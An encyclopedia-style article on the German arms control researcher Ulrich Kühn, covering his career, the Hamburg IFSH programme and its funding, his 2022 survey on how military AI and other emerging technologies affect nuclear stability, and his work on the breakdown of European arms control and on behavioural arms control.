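# Ulrich Kühn on AI, emerging technology and nuclear stability in Europe

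## Who Ulrich Kühn is and the concepts he works with

Ulrich Kühn is a German political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, arms control and European security. He works at Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH, its German initials), where he leads a research area called Arms Control and Emerging Technologies. Much of his work concerns the risk of nuclear war between Russia and the NATO countries, and how governments could lower it. Arms control means agreed limits, reductions or rules on weapons and their use, including measures to reduce the risk of war. Emerging technologies are those that are not yet mature or widely used but that experts expect to have a major effect on peace and security. Artificial intelligence is one of them, though Kühn writes about it less than the name of his research area suggests.

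### Career and posts

Kühn took a first degree in history and German literature at Bonn, then a master's in peace research and a doctorate in political science at Hamburg, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Ulrich Kühn*, his profile at the Washington think tank. Before completing the doctorate in 2015, he worked for the German Federal Foreign Office and held a United Nations disarmament fellowship (2011). VCDNP (2017), the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, called him a government analyst on nuclear arms control at the Foreign Office, while Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Ulrich Kühn*, an author note from a German political foundation, describes him as an external advisor to the ministry's disarmament division.

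After a fellowship at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, he moved to IFSH, where he founded the Deep Cuts Commission in 2013. The commission brought together German, Russian and American strategy experts, technical specialists and former officials to look for ways to overcome obstacles to further nuclear reductions. It held its first workshop in Hamburg that October (Deep Cuts Commission, 2014). The partners were the Arms Control Association in Washington and IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The Foreign Office and the city of Hamburg funded the commission, according to IFSH (2013).

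From 2016 to 2017 Kühn was a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow at Carnegie, where he worked on a long study of how a conflict between NATO and Russia could escalate in the Baltic region. He joined the Vienna Center in November 2017 and later returned to IFSH, where he took charge of the arms control programme on 1 October 2019. An undated author note in IPS Journal lists him as the programme's deputy head, presumably from the months before that appointment.

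He still runs it. His IFSH staff profile, *Dr. Ulrich Kühn*, also lists him as head of the institute's knowledge transfer and a member of its extended executive board. At Harvard, he is an associate of the Belfer Center and co-convenes a research network on rethinking nuclear deterrence, according to the center's *Ulrich Kühn*. The IFSH profile, from April 2026, and the Belfer profile, from June, also list him as a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, but that post has ended. The Carnegie Endowment still listed him as a nonresident scholar on 14 May 2026, but by 13 July Carnegie India's *Ulrich Kühn* listed him as a former one. Carnegie gives no leaving date, and he may have left before the entry changed, so the IFSH and Belfer profiles were either still correct at the time or slightly out of date.

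His publications give a fair idea of his expertise. The list in IFSH's *Dr. Ulrich Kühn* has nine entries for books and edited volumes and 41 for journal articles between 2015 and 2026, counting some reprints and translations. No title mentions AI. The only two that mention emerging technologies are a 2025 special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on how to govern them, which he edited with the US-based scholar Heather Williams, and the introduction to that issue. By contrast, sixteen of the journal entries have Europe in the title. Five name the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

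Titles are a rough measure, and the list omits research reports, including Kühn's main study of emerging technologies such as AI, a 2022 expert survey he wrote with Marina Favaro and Neil Renic. Still, he has published far more of his own views on Russia, NATO and German nuclear policy than on machine learning. His staff profile shows the same emphasis, listing his research interests as nuclear weapons policies, conventional deterrence, European security, the war in Ukraine, and the security policies of China, Russia and the United States.

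### The Hamburg programme and its funding

The programme began in January 2019 with a grant from the Foreign Office. Germany's community of arms control researchers had been shrinking for years as older scholars retired and money ran short, while arms control treaties were collapsing. The ministry wanted to rebuild the expertise. Foreign Minister Heiko Maas opened the project at Hamburg's city hall on 21 May 2019 and said the funding should help make IFSH one of Europe's leading centres for arms control research, according to IFSH's *Jahresbericht 2019* (2020). The physicist Götz Neuneck led the project until he retired that autumn, and Kühn succeeded him.

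IFSH's *Review-Bericht Forschungs- und Transferprojekt Rüstungskontrolle und Neue Technologien* (2021), the team's own report to a review panel, puts the ministry's contribution for 2019 to 2022 at just under €4 million, with another €450,000 from Hamburg's science authority. It was the biggest arms control research project Germany had ever funded. According to IFSH's *Major success for Hamburg's arms control research*, the ministry then granted a further €4.2 million for four more years, with Kühn and the physicist Moritz Kütt as joint leaders. That grant runs until 2026.

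IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* lists the fields of work as weapons of mass destruction, new technologies, conventional forces, verification (checking that a state keeps to an agreement), the ways wars escalate, the consequences of war, and global orders. Kühn's colleagues have done much of the technical work. Kütt led the development of a method for monitoring Russian missiles by satellite without a treaty, and helped build a virtual-reality simulation of an American president deciding whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Christian Alwardt, another physicist, studied how armed forces use AI to process sensor data. Renic wrote on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 Anja Dahlmann published an article on the stalled international debate about regulating them. Kühn's contributions to the early programme included a 2020 report in which Chinese, Russian and American experts examined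 whether their three countries could agree on nuclear limits.

The team also has a duty to advise politicians and inform the public. Between 2019 and 2022 it counted 302 publications, 444 interviews and 204 interactions with policy-makers, according to IFSH's *Research and Transfer Project Arms Control and Emerging Technologies*. In one case, team member Alexander Graef suggested how to respond when the United States prepared to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which lets member states fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. His proposals reappeared almost unchanged in a motion from Germany's governing coalition.

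The project is close to its funder, which matters when weighing such advice. Kühn met regularly with the ministry's planning staff, and the whole team held an annual planning session with them. The ministry and the institute agreed on a document setting targets for the project. They also planned for researchers to spend time working inside the ministry, but the pandemic disrupted the plan. Kühn had worked for the Foreign Office, which had helped pay for Deep Cuts.

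There is little sign that the Foreign Office's grant led Kühn to agree with the ministry. In 2020 he and his colleagues Pia Fuhrhop and Oliver Meier proposed that the United States withdraw its nuclear weapons from Germany, tied to a moratorium on new nuclear deployments by NATO and Russia. The Foreign Office was among the proposal's critics, IFSH notes, but it still renewed the grant.

The funding probably matters more for the choice of question. The project's stated goal was to identify how Germany could make cooperative approaches to arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament more effective. A researcher who takes on that brief has already accepted that cooperation is worth pursuing, and someone who thinks Germany should put rearmament first would have chosen a different question. The team acknowledges its leanings in its 2021 report, which describes most members as linking their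 proposals to cooperative security. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but the case for arms control coming out of Hamburg deserves the same scrutiny as a case for new missiles from an institute funded by a defence ministry. The programme's claims about its own success also need some caution, since they rely on the team's own figures.

### An early view on regulating new technology

Three weeks after taking over, Kühn gave an interview to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes. In the interview, *Non-Proliferation and Emerging Technologies* (Kühn 2019), he declined to predict how the new technologies would affect arms control: "To be honest, we do not know yet." He said machine learning might make fully autonomous weapons possible and change how people think about war. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre towards their targets at more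 than five times the speed of sound, might fill only a niche. He disliked the "hype" around the whole subject and pointed out that some technologies stagnate for decades, giving AI as his example.

Kühn mainly criticized policy-makers who believed, wrongly in his view, that they had already missed their chance to regulate dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. He said states had needed more than 40 years to agree on the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. He recommended that the European Union provide steadier research funding and adopt export controls that involve industry early.

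The missile example supports only part of this. It shows that governments can agree on rules long after a technology appears. It also shows the harm delay can do, because by the time the control regime was created in 1987, the superpowers had deployed thousands of missiles and other countries had acquired their own. Missiles also came mostly from state programmes, whereas private companies now drive much of the innovation, as the project's 2021 report notes. And AI has moved quickly since 2019, which makes a 40-year wait much less reassuring than it sounded then. Kühn's argument is better read as the modest claim that lateness alone is no excuse for giving up. Whether the major powers want rules is a separate matter. The 2021 report is pessimistic about this and blames the strategic interests of the United States, Russia, China and others for the lack of progress on autonomous weapons.

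### Strategic stability

Most of Kühn's work on nuclear risk is based on the idea of strategic stability, a relationship between nuclear powers in which neither side has strong reasons to strike first or to build up its nuclear forces.

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each have ten missiles in ten underground silos. Each missile carries one warhead, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If A fires all ten, it destroys five of B's silos. B still has five missiles, enough to devastate five of A's cities, and A has none left. Striking first is therefore a terrible idea for either state.

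If both sides then refit their missiles with three warheads each, seven missiles carry 21 warheads, one more than an attacker needs to destroy all ten silos. Whoever fires first disarms the enemy and keeps three missiles in reserve. In a crisis, A's leaders may not want war but still worry that they could lose everything if they wait. B's leaders can guess this, which gives them a reason to hurry too. The number of missiles has not changed, but the two states have lost crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

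Arms race stability means that states have no incentive to enlarge or improve their nuclear forces. It can fail even when there is no crisis. Suppose only A refits its missiles, and B responds by building ten more silos with a single-warhead missile in each. A's 30 warheads can now destroy only fifteen of B's twenty silos, so B would keep five missiles after an attack. But B's twenty warheads are exactly enough to destroy A's ten silos. B built the new silos to protect itself, but they give A a reason to build more. B could instead have moved its original ten missiles to submarines that A cannot find, which would have protected them without adding to the threat against A. An agreement to return to one warhead per missile, with inspections, would have helped both sides.

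Surviving missiles deter an attack only if someone can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. If A could disable B's radars or cut the lines to its launch crews, B's five surviving missiles might be useless. A faulty radar warning could be just as dangerous, because it could convince B's leaders that the attack they feared had begun.

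Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's promise to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own and relies on such a promise from the United States. Both the ally and the adversary have to find the promise credible. It is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own territory, because a country that keeps it risks the destruction of its own cities.

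Kühn calls the concept of strategic stability "conceptually fuzzy" and says it is under immense pressure from the growing number of nuclear powers that matter, novel technologies, the worsening crisis in arms control, and a growing acceptance of "softer" norms. He makes this argument in *Strategic Stability in the 21st Century* (2023), his introduction to a special issue he edited for the *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament*. He also argues that the nuclear-armed states worry about instability more than they have since the worst crises of the Cold War. He wants scholars to clarify the challenges and offer approaches that governments can use.

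Adding a third state, C, to the same invented example shows why numbers matter. C also has ten single-warhead missiles. A and B together have twenty warheads, enough to destroy all of C's silos. If C doubles its force to be safe against both, it can disarm either of them alone. No level of forces makes all three feel secure while their missiles are in silos that the others can target.

Technology can have a similar effect without changing the number of weapons. If A learns to find B's submarines, ten missiles that were safe last year can now be targeted. The *Call for Papers* for the special issue, from Kühn's institute, IFSH, asked contributors how technological change affects strategic stability and how governments could limit the damage. According to IFSH's *Strategic Stability in the 21st Century*, two of the four resulting articles dealt with technology. Williams and Favaro wrote on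 emerging technologies and crisis stability, and Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto compared how Americans and Russians talk about military AI.

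## How AI and other new technologies could raise or lower nuclear risk

Kühn's main work on AI is *Negative Multiplicity* (2022), a survey of other specialists' expectations. In the autumn of 2021, Favaro, Renic and Kühn asked 30 experts how twelve emerging technologies would affect nuclear stability and the protection of people in war up to 2040.

Four of the technologies are military uses of AI in weapons, cyber operations, information warfare (deepfakes, for example) and C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). The other eight are anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, two uses of quantum technology, physical and cognitive human enhancement, and synthetic biology.

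### How the survey worked

Each expert assessed at least five technologies and received 54 questions about each one. Fifteen were about how mature the technology was in the United States, Russia and China, how mature it would be by 2030 and 2040, and what was driving or delaying it. The other 39 were about its impact, with 11 on arms race stability, 10 on crisis stability and 18 on humanitarian principles (the legal and moral limits on force, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians).

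The experts scored each impact from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent"). Most impact questions came in pairs, one about how much the technology could help and one about how much harm it could do, because the same technology can do both. The experts could also explain their scores in writing, and in November 2021 they discussed the first results with the authors in four small groups.

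This produced about 8,000 scores, which the authors used to group the technologies by k-means clustering. The algorithm treats each technology as a point whose position depends on its scores, and assigns every point to the nearest of several randomly placed centres. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. The authors settled on five clusters.

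### What the experts expected

The experts expected every technology to weaken at least one of arms race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles. They expected six to weaken all three: AI for weapons, AI for cyber operations, AI for information warfare, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons and directed-energy weapons.

AI for C4ISR was the only technology the experts scored as strengthening both kinds of stability, though they thought it would weaken humanitarian principles. Its average scores for help and harm were so close that the authors call it the most "neutral" of the twelve technologies. The experts' written comments were more pessimistic than their scores. Several thought that Russia and China would try to catch up with the American lead in this field, which would intensify the competition. One suggested that states might lose interest in arms control if they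 could learn more about their enemies from AI than from inspections.

The most worrying cluster combines AI for information warfare with anti-satellite, directed-energy and hypersonic weapons. According to the experts, an attacker could use lasers or anti-satellite weapons to blind the satellites that warn of a missile launch, and false reports to confuse the victim's leaders. Hypersonic missiles could then destroy command posts deep inside the country. Leaders who feared such an attack would have a reason to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them.

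The authors coined the term "negative multiplicity" for the mostly harmful, simultaneous and sometimes similar effects of many new technologies. They conclude that technologies with little in common technically can have similar effects, so studying or regulating them one at a time is a mistake.

The clusters are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Before the survey, the authors had sorted the technologies into four categories: AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and human enhancement, and a mixed category of projectiles, propulsion and platforms. The algorithm largely reproduced these categories. It moved only AI for information warfare to a different category, the mixed one. The other eleven technologies stayed with their original neighbours, except synthetic biology, which was separated from human enhancement and placed on its own. The authors have a point, since lasers and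 hypersonic missiles are different things, but the position of only one technology is a real surprise. The experts' comments about combined attacks are better evidence than the clusters.

The authors also found that 30 experts believe an arms race is under way. In their summary they call this "evidence of an ongoing arms race", but they concede later in the report that they measured perceptions and not objective reality.

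### A worked example: AI in early warning

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are in a crisis, and A uses AI to combine data from its satellites and radars. One of A's satellites detects a burst of heat in B's territory. It could be a missile launch, a fire or sunlight reflected off clouds.

If all goes well, the system compares the signal with the radar data and thousands of earlier readings and classifies the heat as a fire within seconds. The officers on duty then have several minutes to check this. Without the system, A might have sent its bombers into the air as a precaution, and B might have mistaken this for the start of an attack. The experts thought that such clearer information could reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act has an escalatory effect that was not intended.

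But the system could also classify the fire as a launch. Its designers had no data from real nuclear attacks and had to train it on tests and simulations. B, or someone else, may have fed it false data. The officers have seen it give the right answer every night for years, so they accept this one too. The surveyed experts named automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, as a likely cause of miscalculation. A's leaders now have a few minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles. If the system also recommends a response without showing its reasons, it may push them further towards acting, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warn in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

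A more accurate system can make A less safe if its officers trust it too much. Suppose A's old system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 nights, and the officers, who distrust it, catch 99 out of 100 false alarms. A's leaders then receive a false report of an attack once in 100,000 nights. The AI system gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 nights, but the officers trust it and catch just 80 out of 100. The leaders now receive a false report once in 50,000 nights, twice as often as before. The new system makes A safer only if the officers still catch more than 90 out of 100 false alarms.

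The figures are invented, but they show why the human check matters as much as the machine. Officers need a second source of information that doesn't depend on the same sensors or software, and enough time to use it. AI can save time by processing the data faster, but that time is lost if commanders then shorten the deadline for a decision.

The nuclear forces themselves matter even more. The same false alarm is far more dangerous if A's missiles are in vulnerable silos than if they are safely hidden on submarines, because with submarines its leaders can wait to see whether anything explodes.

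Keeping a human in charge is not enough to prevent the bad outcome, because in the example humans make every decision but rely on a false report. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over nuclear use. Messmer, an analyst at the London think tank Chatham House, also argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI in early warning could help to prevent escalation, but only if the risks are better understood. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a project description from the Bavarian research institute bidt, is more pessimistic and forecasts that growing complexity will make early warning systems increasingly hard to control.

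### How far to trust the survey

All 30 experts worked in Western Europe or North America, and Favaro and colleagues recruited them through their own professional networks. This affects the most positive results most. The researchers acknowledge that the experts often judged an effect positive because it would strengthen the United States or its allies. A Russian or Chinese expert might well see better American surveillance as a threat. The favourable score for AI in C4ISR therefore partly reflects a judgement that the United States and its allies will have the best version of it.

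The questions also favoured C4ISR. Eight of the ten questions on crisis stability were about whether a technology would help or harm nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the quality of information, decision time and situational awareness, all of which C4ISR is meant to improve. Only one was about whether the technology could help a state carry out a disarming first strike. Yet AI that gives one state a clearer picture of the world may also show it where another keeps its mobile missiles, which would give the second state good reason to worry.

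The sample was also small. Experts gave about 8,000 scores, compared with the more than 17,000 there would have been if every expert had scored every technology. On average, roughly fourteen experts scored each technology. An average from so few people, all from similar backgrounds, can indicate a strong shared concern but cannot support fine distinctions.

The clustering also has problems. The algorithm sorted only twelve technologies using 48 scores for each, and with so many dimensions the distances between points tend to become similar. The authors checked for this and judged their clusters to be robust. They also calculated a silhouette score, which compares how close points are to others in their own cluster with how far they are from the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means overlapping clusters. Theirs was below 0.5, which they consider reasonable,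 but they don't give the exact figure. Nine of the 48 scores also appear to be forecasts of maturity, so some technologies may have been grouped together partly because they are expected to mature at the same time.

The experts expected all twelve technologies to be ready for use by 2040 in all three countries. The authors suspect that their choice of 2040 as the end date influenced this answer. For almost every technology, the experts disagreed more about how mature it was in 2021 than about how mature it would be in the future. That would be odd for real forecasts, so they more likely assumed that every technology would reach the top of the scale eventually. The authors also cite earlier research showing that forecasts of military technology have been less accurate for information technologies than for physical ones, and that experts have been no better than laypeople at predicting progress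 in AI.

The experts finished answering three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a year before the release of ChatGPT. They already disagreed most about Russia's technological prospects, and the authors expect sanctions to make the country's progress harder.

The survey offers only indirect evidence about Europe. Its stability questions focused on U.S. relations with Russia and with China. One pair of questions covered how the spread of each technology to other countries would affect regional stability, but it treated Europe and East Asia together. The survey did not separately examine a crisis between Russia and NATO's European members, the subject of much of Kühn's other work.

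### Does AI stabilise or destabilise?

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams take the optimistic side in *The Unavoidable Technology: How Artificial Intelligence Can Strengthen Nuclear Stability* (2021). The survey gives this view some support, since the experts scored AI for C4ISR as stabilising and thought AI might help states check compliance with arms control agreements. To help in the example, AI has to leave A's leaders with fewer false reports than they would otherwise receive, but it does not have to be infallible.

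Nelson argues in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* (2025) that some other technologies could also help by strengthening defences or easing the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another. Nelson thinks this is more likely if the technologies spread and governments combine them with limits on the qualities of weapons rather than their numbers.

Optimists and pessimists have worked together. Williams commented on a draft of *Negative Multiplicity* and later wrote an article with its lead author, *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), on the war in Ukraine and the risk of nuclear escalation. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) uses the same phrase for states' belief that advanced capabilities allow them to control escalation, which tends to make them more aggressive. This is a serious objection to the optimistic case, because leaders who think they see the battlefield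 clearly may take risks they would have avoided if they had known less.

New technology can also unsettle leaders who are trying to be careful. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue that it casts doubt on the prospects for stability. They warn that new tools could upset established routines during a crisis, and that AI decision aids could "hallucinate", or produce false information. They accept that emerging technologies can also contribute to stability.

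The SIPRI paper also describes how AI can raise nuclear risk without being part of any nuclear system. Some American satellites give warning of both nuclear and conventional attacks. If a state used AI in a cyberattack on such a satellite to gain an advantage in a conventional war, the United States might think the attacker was trying to blind its nuclear forces. Russia's Iskander launchers pose a similar problem, since they can fire missiles with conventional or nuclear warheads. An AI system that helped NATO find and destroy them could threaten part of Russia's nuclear arsenal even if NATO wanted only to stop conventional attacks. For Europe, this may be a more realistic danger than a computer with authority to launch missiles. A later SIPRI report, Su, Wan and colleagues' *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), also treats AI-enabled non-nuclear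 weapons as a separate risk, alongside AI in NC3 and threats to a state's ability to retaliate.

Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a report for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), expect new technologies to harm strategic stability but find much of the debate "alarmist and unspecific". They ask whether a technology helps a state carry out a first strike, disrupt an enemy's command systems, or protect its own ability to retaliate. This is more useful than giving AI a single score, because AI software can help an attacker find hidden missile launchers or help a defender conceal them. They also admit how little evidence anyone has, quoting the strategist Alain Enthoven's remark to a general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The views of the 30 experts call for the same caution because they face the same lack of evidence.

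Matthew Kroenig's *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War? Bringing Geopolitics Back In* (2021) argues that nuclear danger comes more from rivalry between states than from technology. This argument has some merit. Better American submarine detection might alarm Russia but would hardly make Britain fear an American attack. The surveyed experts also named great-power competition as a main driver of new military technology.

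But a technical change can put two states in much greater danger without making them more hostile, by leaving their leaders less time or making their missiles easier to destroy. The survey cannot show how much of the danger comes from hostility and how much from technology, because its questions on crises concerned only rival powers, with no friendly pair of nuclear states for comparison. Most plausibly, rivalry makes leaders fear an attack, and technology affects how easily that fear can lead to nuclear use.

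### The forecasts and military AI in 2026

*Emerging Technologies* (2026), an article on the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's PRIF Blog, says that drones and military AI had become the most visible of the technologies shaping warfare by November 2026. This broadly fits what the experts said in 2021, when they considered AI for cyber operations and information warfare to be already deployed or close to it. They also agreed completely on how mature AI for cyber operations would be by 2030.

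They were less confident about AI in weapons. Several doubted that it would meet its advocates' expectations, and the group as a whole expected hypersonic, directed-energy and quantum technologies to mature fastest by 2030. The prominence of military AI in 2026 suggests that this emphasis may have been wrong, but prominence doesn't show that the technology works well, and the forecast has four years left.

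The use of AI on the battlefield does not show that it has entered nuclear command. The survey's C4ISR category covers tasks ranging from analysing drone footage to warning of a nuclear attack, and governments keep most details of their nuclear systems secret. The experts' predictions about nuclear stability are even harder to check. More military AI in 2026 would confirm a forecast about deployment, but it would not show whether leaders had become more or less likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

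### Kühn's own position

There appears to be no published statement by Kühn alone on AI in nuclear command. The 30 experts gave the survey's scores, and Favaro, Renic and Kühn jointly wrote its conclusions, so neither necessarily reflects his personal view.

Kühn's solo work is more general. It includes his 2023 introduction on strategic stability and a policy brief for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. According to IFSH's *Perceptions in the Euro-Atlantic*, he argues in the brief that the risk of nuclear use is growing mainly because of renewed competition between the United States and Russia. He therefore seems more inclined to see geopolitics as the main cause of the danger than his co-authored survey might suggest.

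Kühn's view of how much time is left to regulate new technologies is less clear. He rejected the idea that it was already too late, but three years later he and his co-authors warned that the window for preventive arms control "could soon close", although they advised some scepticism about the forecasts behind that warning. The two positions are compatible, but the second leaves governments much less time to act.

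## Why arms control in Europe broke down and what Kühn proposes instead

Kühn's longest work, the book *The Rise and Fall of Cooperative Arms Control in Europe* (2020), is about the agreements through which the United States, Russia and their allies once tried to contain their rivalry. It is largely identical to his doctoral thesis, *Cooperative Arms Control in Europe (1973–2014)* (2015).

Kühn's own term "cooperative arms control in Europe" covers agreements from 1973 to 2014 that aimed to make war less likely between NATO and the Soviet bloc (later Russia), and among the region's other states. Some limited weapons, while others were confidence-building measures, such as notifications, observation visits and hotlines, which make military activity easier to interpret. He leaves out the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

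Kühn treats these agreements as regimes, which in political science are sets of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge. For example, a limit on tanks is a rule, and the idea that no state should be able to launch a surprise attack is a norm behind it. Kühn uses the political scientist Ernst Haas's definition of regime decay as "the gradual disintegration of a previously routinized pattern of conduct". Because decay is gradual, it can continue for years while diplomats still attend the regime's meetings.

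Kühn examined 36 agreements and sorted them into five regimes: the general commitments of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), confidence-building measures, limits on conventional forces, NATO's cooperation with its former adversaries, and arms control in the Balkans. The regimes shared many principles and members, so trouble in one could spread to the others. He checked each agreement for 13 signs of decay and found an average of 3.9. The most common were non-compliance, conflicting interests and issue linkage, which means that progress on one subject is made conditional on another.

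### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks on troop cuts in 1973 but reached no agreement in sixteen years, largely because Moscow would not give up its advantage in numbers. But Mikhail Gorbachev decided that the Soviet economy needed money more than the army did. In December 1988 he announced a cut of half a million soldiers, and new negotiations led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990.

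The treaty set equal ceilings for the two alliances between the Atlantic and the Urals on tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its members destroyed about 70,000 pieces of equipment and opened their bases to inspectors. Western Europe no longer had to fear a massive surprise attack. Moscow could cut its military costs and received large credits, particularly from Germany.

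The design was outdated almost immediately because the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted towards the old eastern ceiling. Russia also objected to special limits on its forces near its northern and southern borders, and exceeded them during the war in Chechnya.

The Clinton administration wanted to enlarge NATO and hoped concessions on the treaty would soften Russian opposition. The treaty's members relaxed the border limits in 1997, but the US Senate attached 14 conditions to its approval. One required the US government to press for the withdrawal of Russian troops stationed in other former Soviet republics without those republics' full consent.

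This demand carried over into the next deal. In Istanbul in 1999, the members signed an adapted treaty with lower ceilings for individual countries, and Russia promised separately to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. In 2002, the NATO states made their ratification conditional on Russia keeping that promise. Russia slowed its withdrawal. The Baltic states joined NATO in 2004 without belonging to the treaty, and in 2007 Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty gave it no right to do so. In 2011, NATO members stopped carrying out parts of the treaty towards Russia. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty.

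The American position rested on a sound principle. In 2005 Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, argued that the treaty was based on a state's right to decide whether foreign troops could be on its territory. But Kühn points out that a Russian withdrawal was also a precondition for Georgia and Moldova to join NATO one day, so the treaty became part of the quarrel over enlargement. NATO's stance also had a serious drawback, since it helped to end inspections of Russian forces throughout European Russia over much smaller deployments in Georgia and Moldova.

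Kühn argues that a working treaty could have addressed the Russian build-up on Ukraine's border in 2014, though he concedes that no existing agreement could have dealt with the covert methods Russia used in Crimea. His claim about the build-up needs some caution, because satellite images showed a much larger one for months before February 2022 and Russia still invaded. Inspections help a government that fears its exercises will look like preparations for war, but they do much less to stop a government that is really preparing for one.

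### Why the system decayed

Kühn compares explanations from five schools of international relations theory and finds several linked causes, none of them decisive alone. The Soviet collapse left the United States strong enough to get its way on most questions, above all NATO enlargement. Russia went along with arrangements it disliked because it was weak and needed Western money. After 2001 Washington turned its attention to terrorism and later China, and saw less reason to compensate Moscow, just as Russia's economy was recovering.

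The founding principles were also vague. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act recognises each state's right to join alliances but refers to the "indivisibility" of security. NATO could cite the right to join alliances in favour of enlargement, and Russia could cite indivisibility against it.

Kühn blames Russia's leaders for refusing to accept their country's loss of power and for breaking rules they had agreed to. He rejects the idea that the West is mainly responsible for the decay of arms control or for the conflict in Ukraine, but he criticizes Western governments for failing to build a fair system and then standing by while the agreements eroded. He doubts that NATO enlargement threatened Russia's survival, since Russia's nuclear arsenal protects it from attack, and suspects that Moscow cared more about status and influence.

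Kühn therefore concludes that any new attempt at arms control must first settle whether the West would concede Russia a sphere of influence, and on what conditions. Such a concession would harm Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova. Because the study deliberately concentrates on Washington and Moscow, it offers little basis for judging whether that harm is acceptable.

Another weakness of the method is that non-compliance, one of the 13 signs of decay, is also much of what decay consists of, so counting it does little to explain the causes. Kühn's best comparison is with the Balkan agreements, which copied much of the CFE Treaty's design and were still working in 2014. In the Balkans, however, Washington and Moscow both wanted peace and neither had to limit its own forces. This suggests that conflicting interests did more damage than poor design.

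### The nuclear treaties and the end of New START

In *The Crisis of Nuclear Arms Control*, Kühn (2022) covers the treaties that his thesis left out. According to *New Publication*, IFSH's summary of the article, he dates their peak from 1972 to 2001 and the crisis from 2002. He attributes the earlier success to three factors that later weakened, and he sees the first signs of an arms race between the United States, Russia and China. His dates closely match those of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002.

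Kühn completed the article before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and arms control has deteriorated further since. The INF Treaty had already ended in 2019. That left New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so it expired in February 2026 with no successor ready.

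Satellites can replace some of the lost information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025) proposes using government and commercial images for this, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Remote sensing could help fill void in nuclear inspections, report says* (2025). Satellite images can show a new silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside, which New START's inspectors could check.

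### Behavioural arms control

In *A New Approach to Arms Control* (2023), Kühn and Heather Williams declared that traditional arms control had broken down altogether. Their alternative is behavioural arms control, which they define in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (2024) as informal initiatives that make escalation less likely by addressing what armed forces do rather than which weapons they have.

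Such initiatives don't require a treaty. Governments can make a joint declaration or coordinate separate promises, as Washington and Moscow did when they cut their short-range nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War. An American president would not need the Senate's approval, which partisan division has made very hard to get. The initiatives can also cover cyber operations, space and AI, and include countries without nuclear weapons.

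The essay is mainly about China, which has refused to negotiate limits on its growing nuclear forces. Kühn and Williams give Washington three principles for engaging it:

- Accept that the approach used with Moscow may not work, and start with subjects that interest Beijing instead of verified limits on its nuclear weapons.
- Make sure that any measure to reduce risk benefits both sides.
- Appeal to China's wish for recognition as a responsible great power, especially among countries of the Global South.

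Their most practical proposal is for China and the United States to notify each other before they launch ballistic missiles. Both already have such an arrangement with Russia. They also suggest discouraging cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on early-warning satellites, and pledging not to test weapons that enter orbit before descending on their targets. More ambitiously, they want the two countries to limit their production of material for nuclear weapons, and they want Washington to consider acknowledging that each country can destroy the other. American allies in Asia dislike the idea of this acknowledgment because it might make the United States seem less willing to defend them.

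Kühn's account of how arms control in Europe broke down supports this approach. Issue linkage, which makes progress on one issue depend on another, helped bring down the CFE Treaty and spread the damage to other agreements. Small, separate promises should be less vulnerable, because states could still announce missile tests while quarrelling over satellites.

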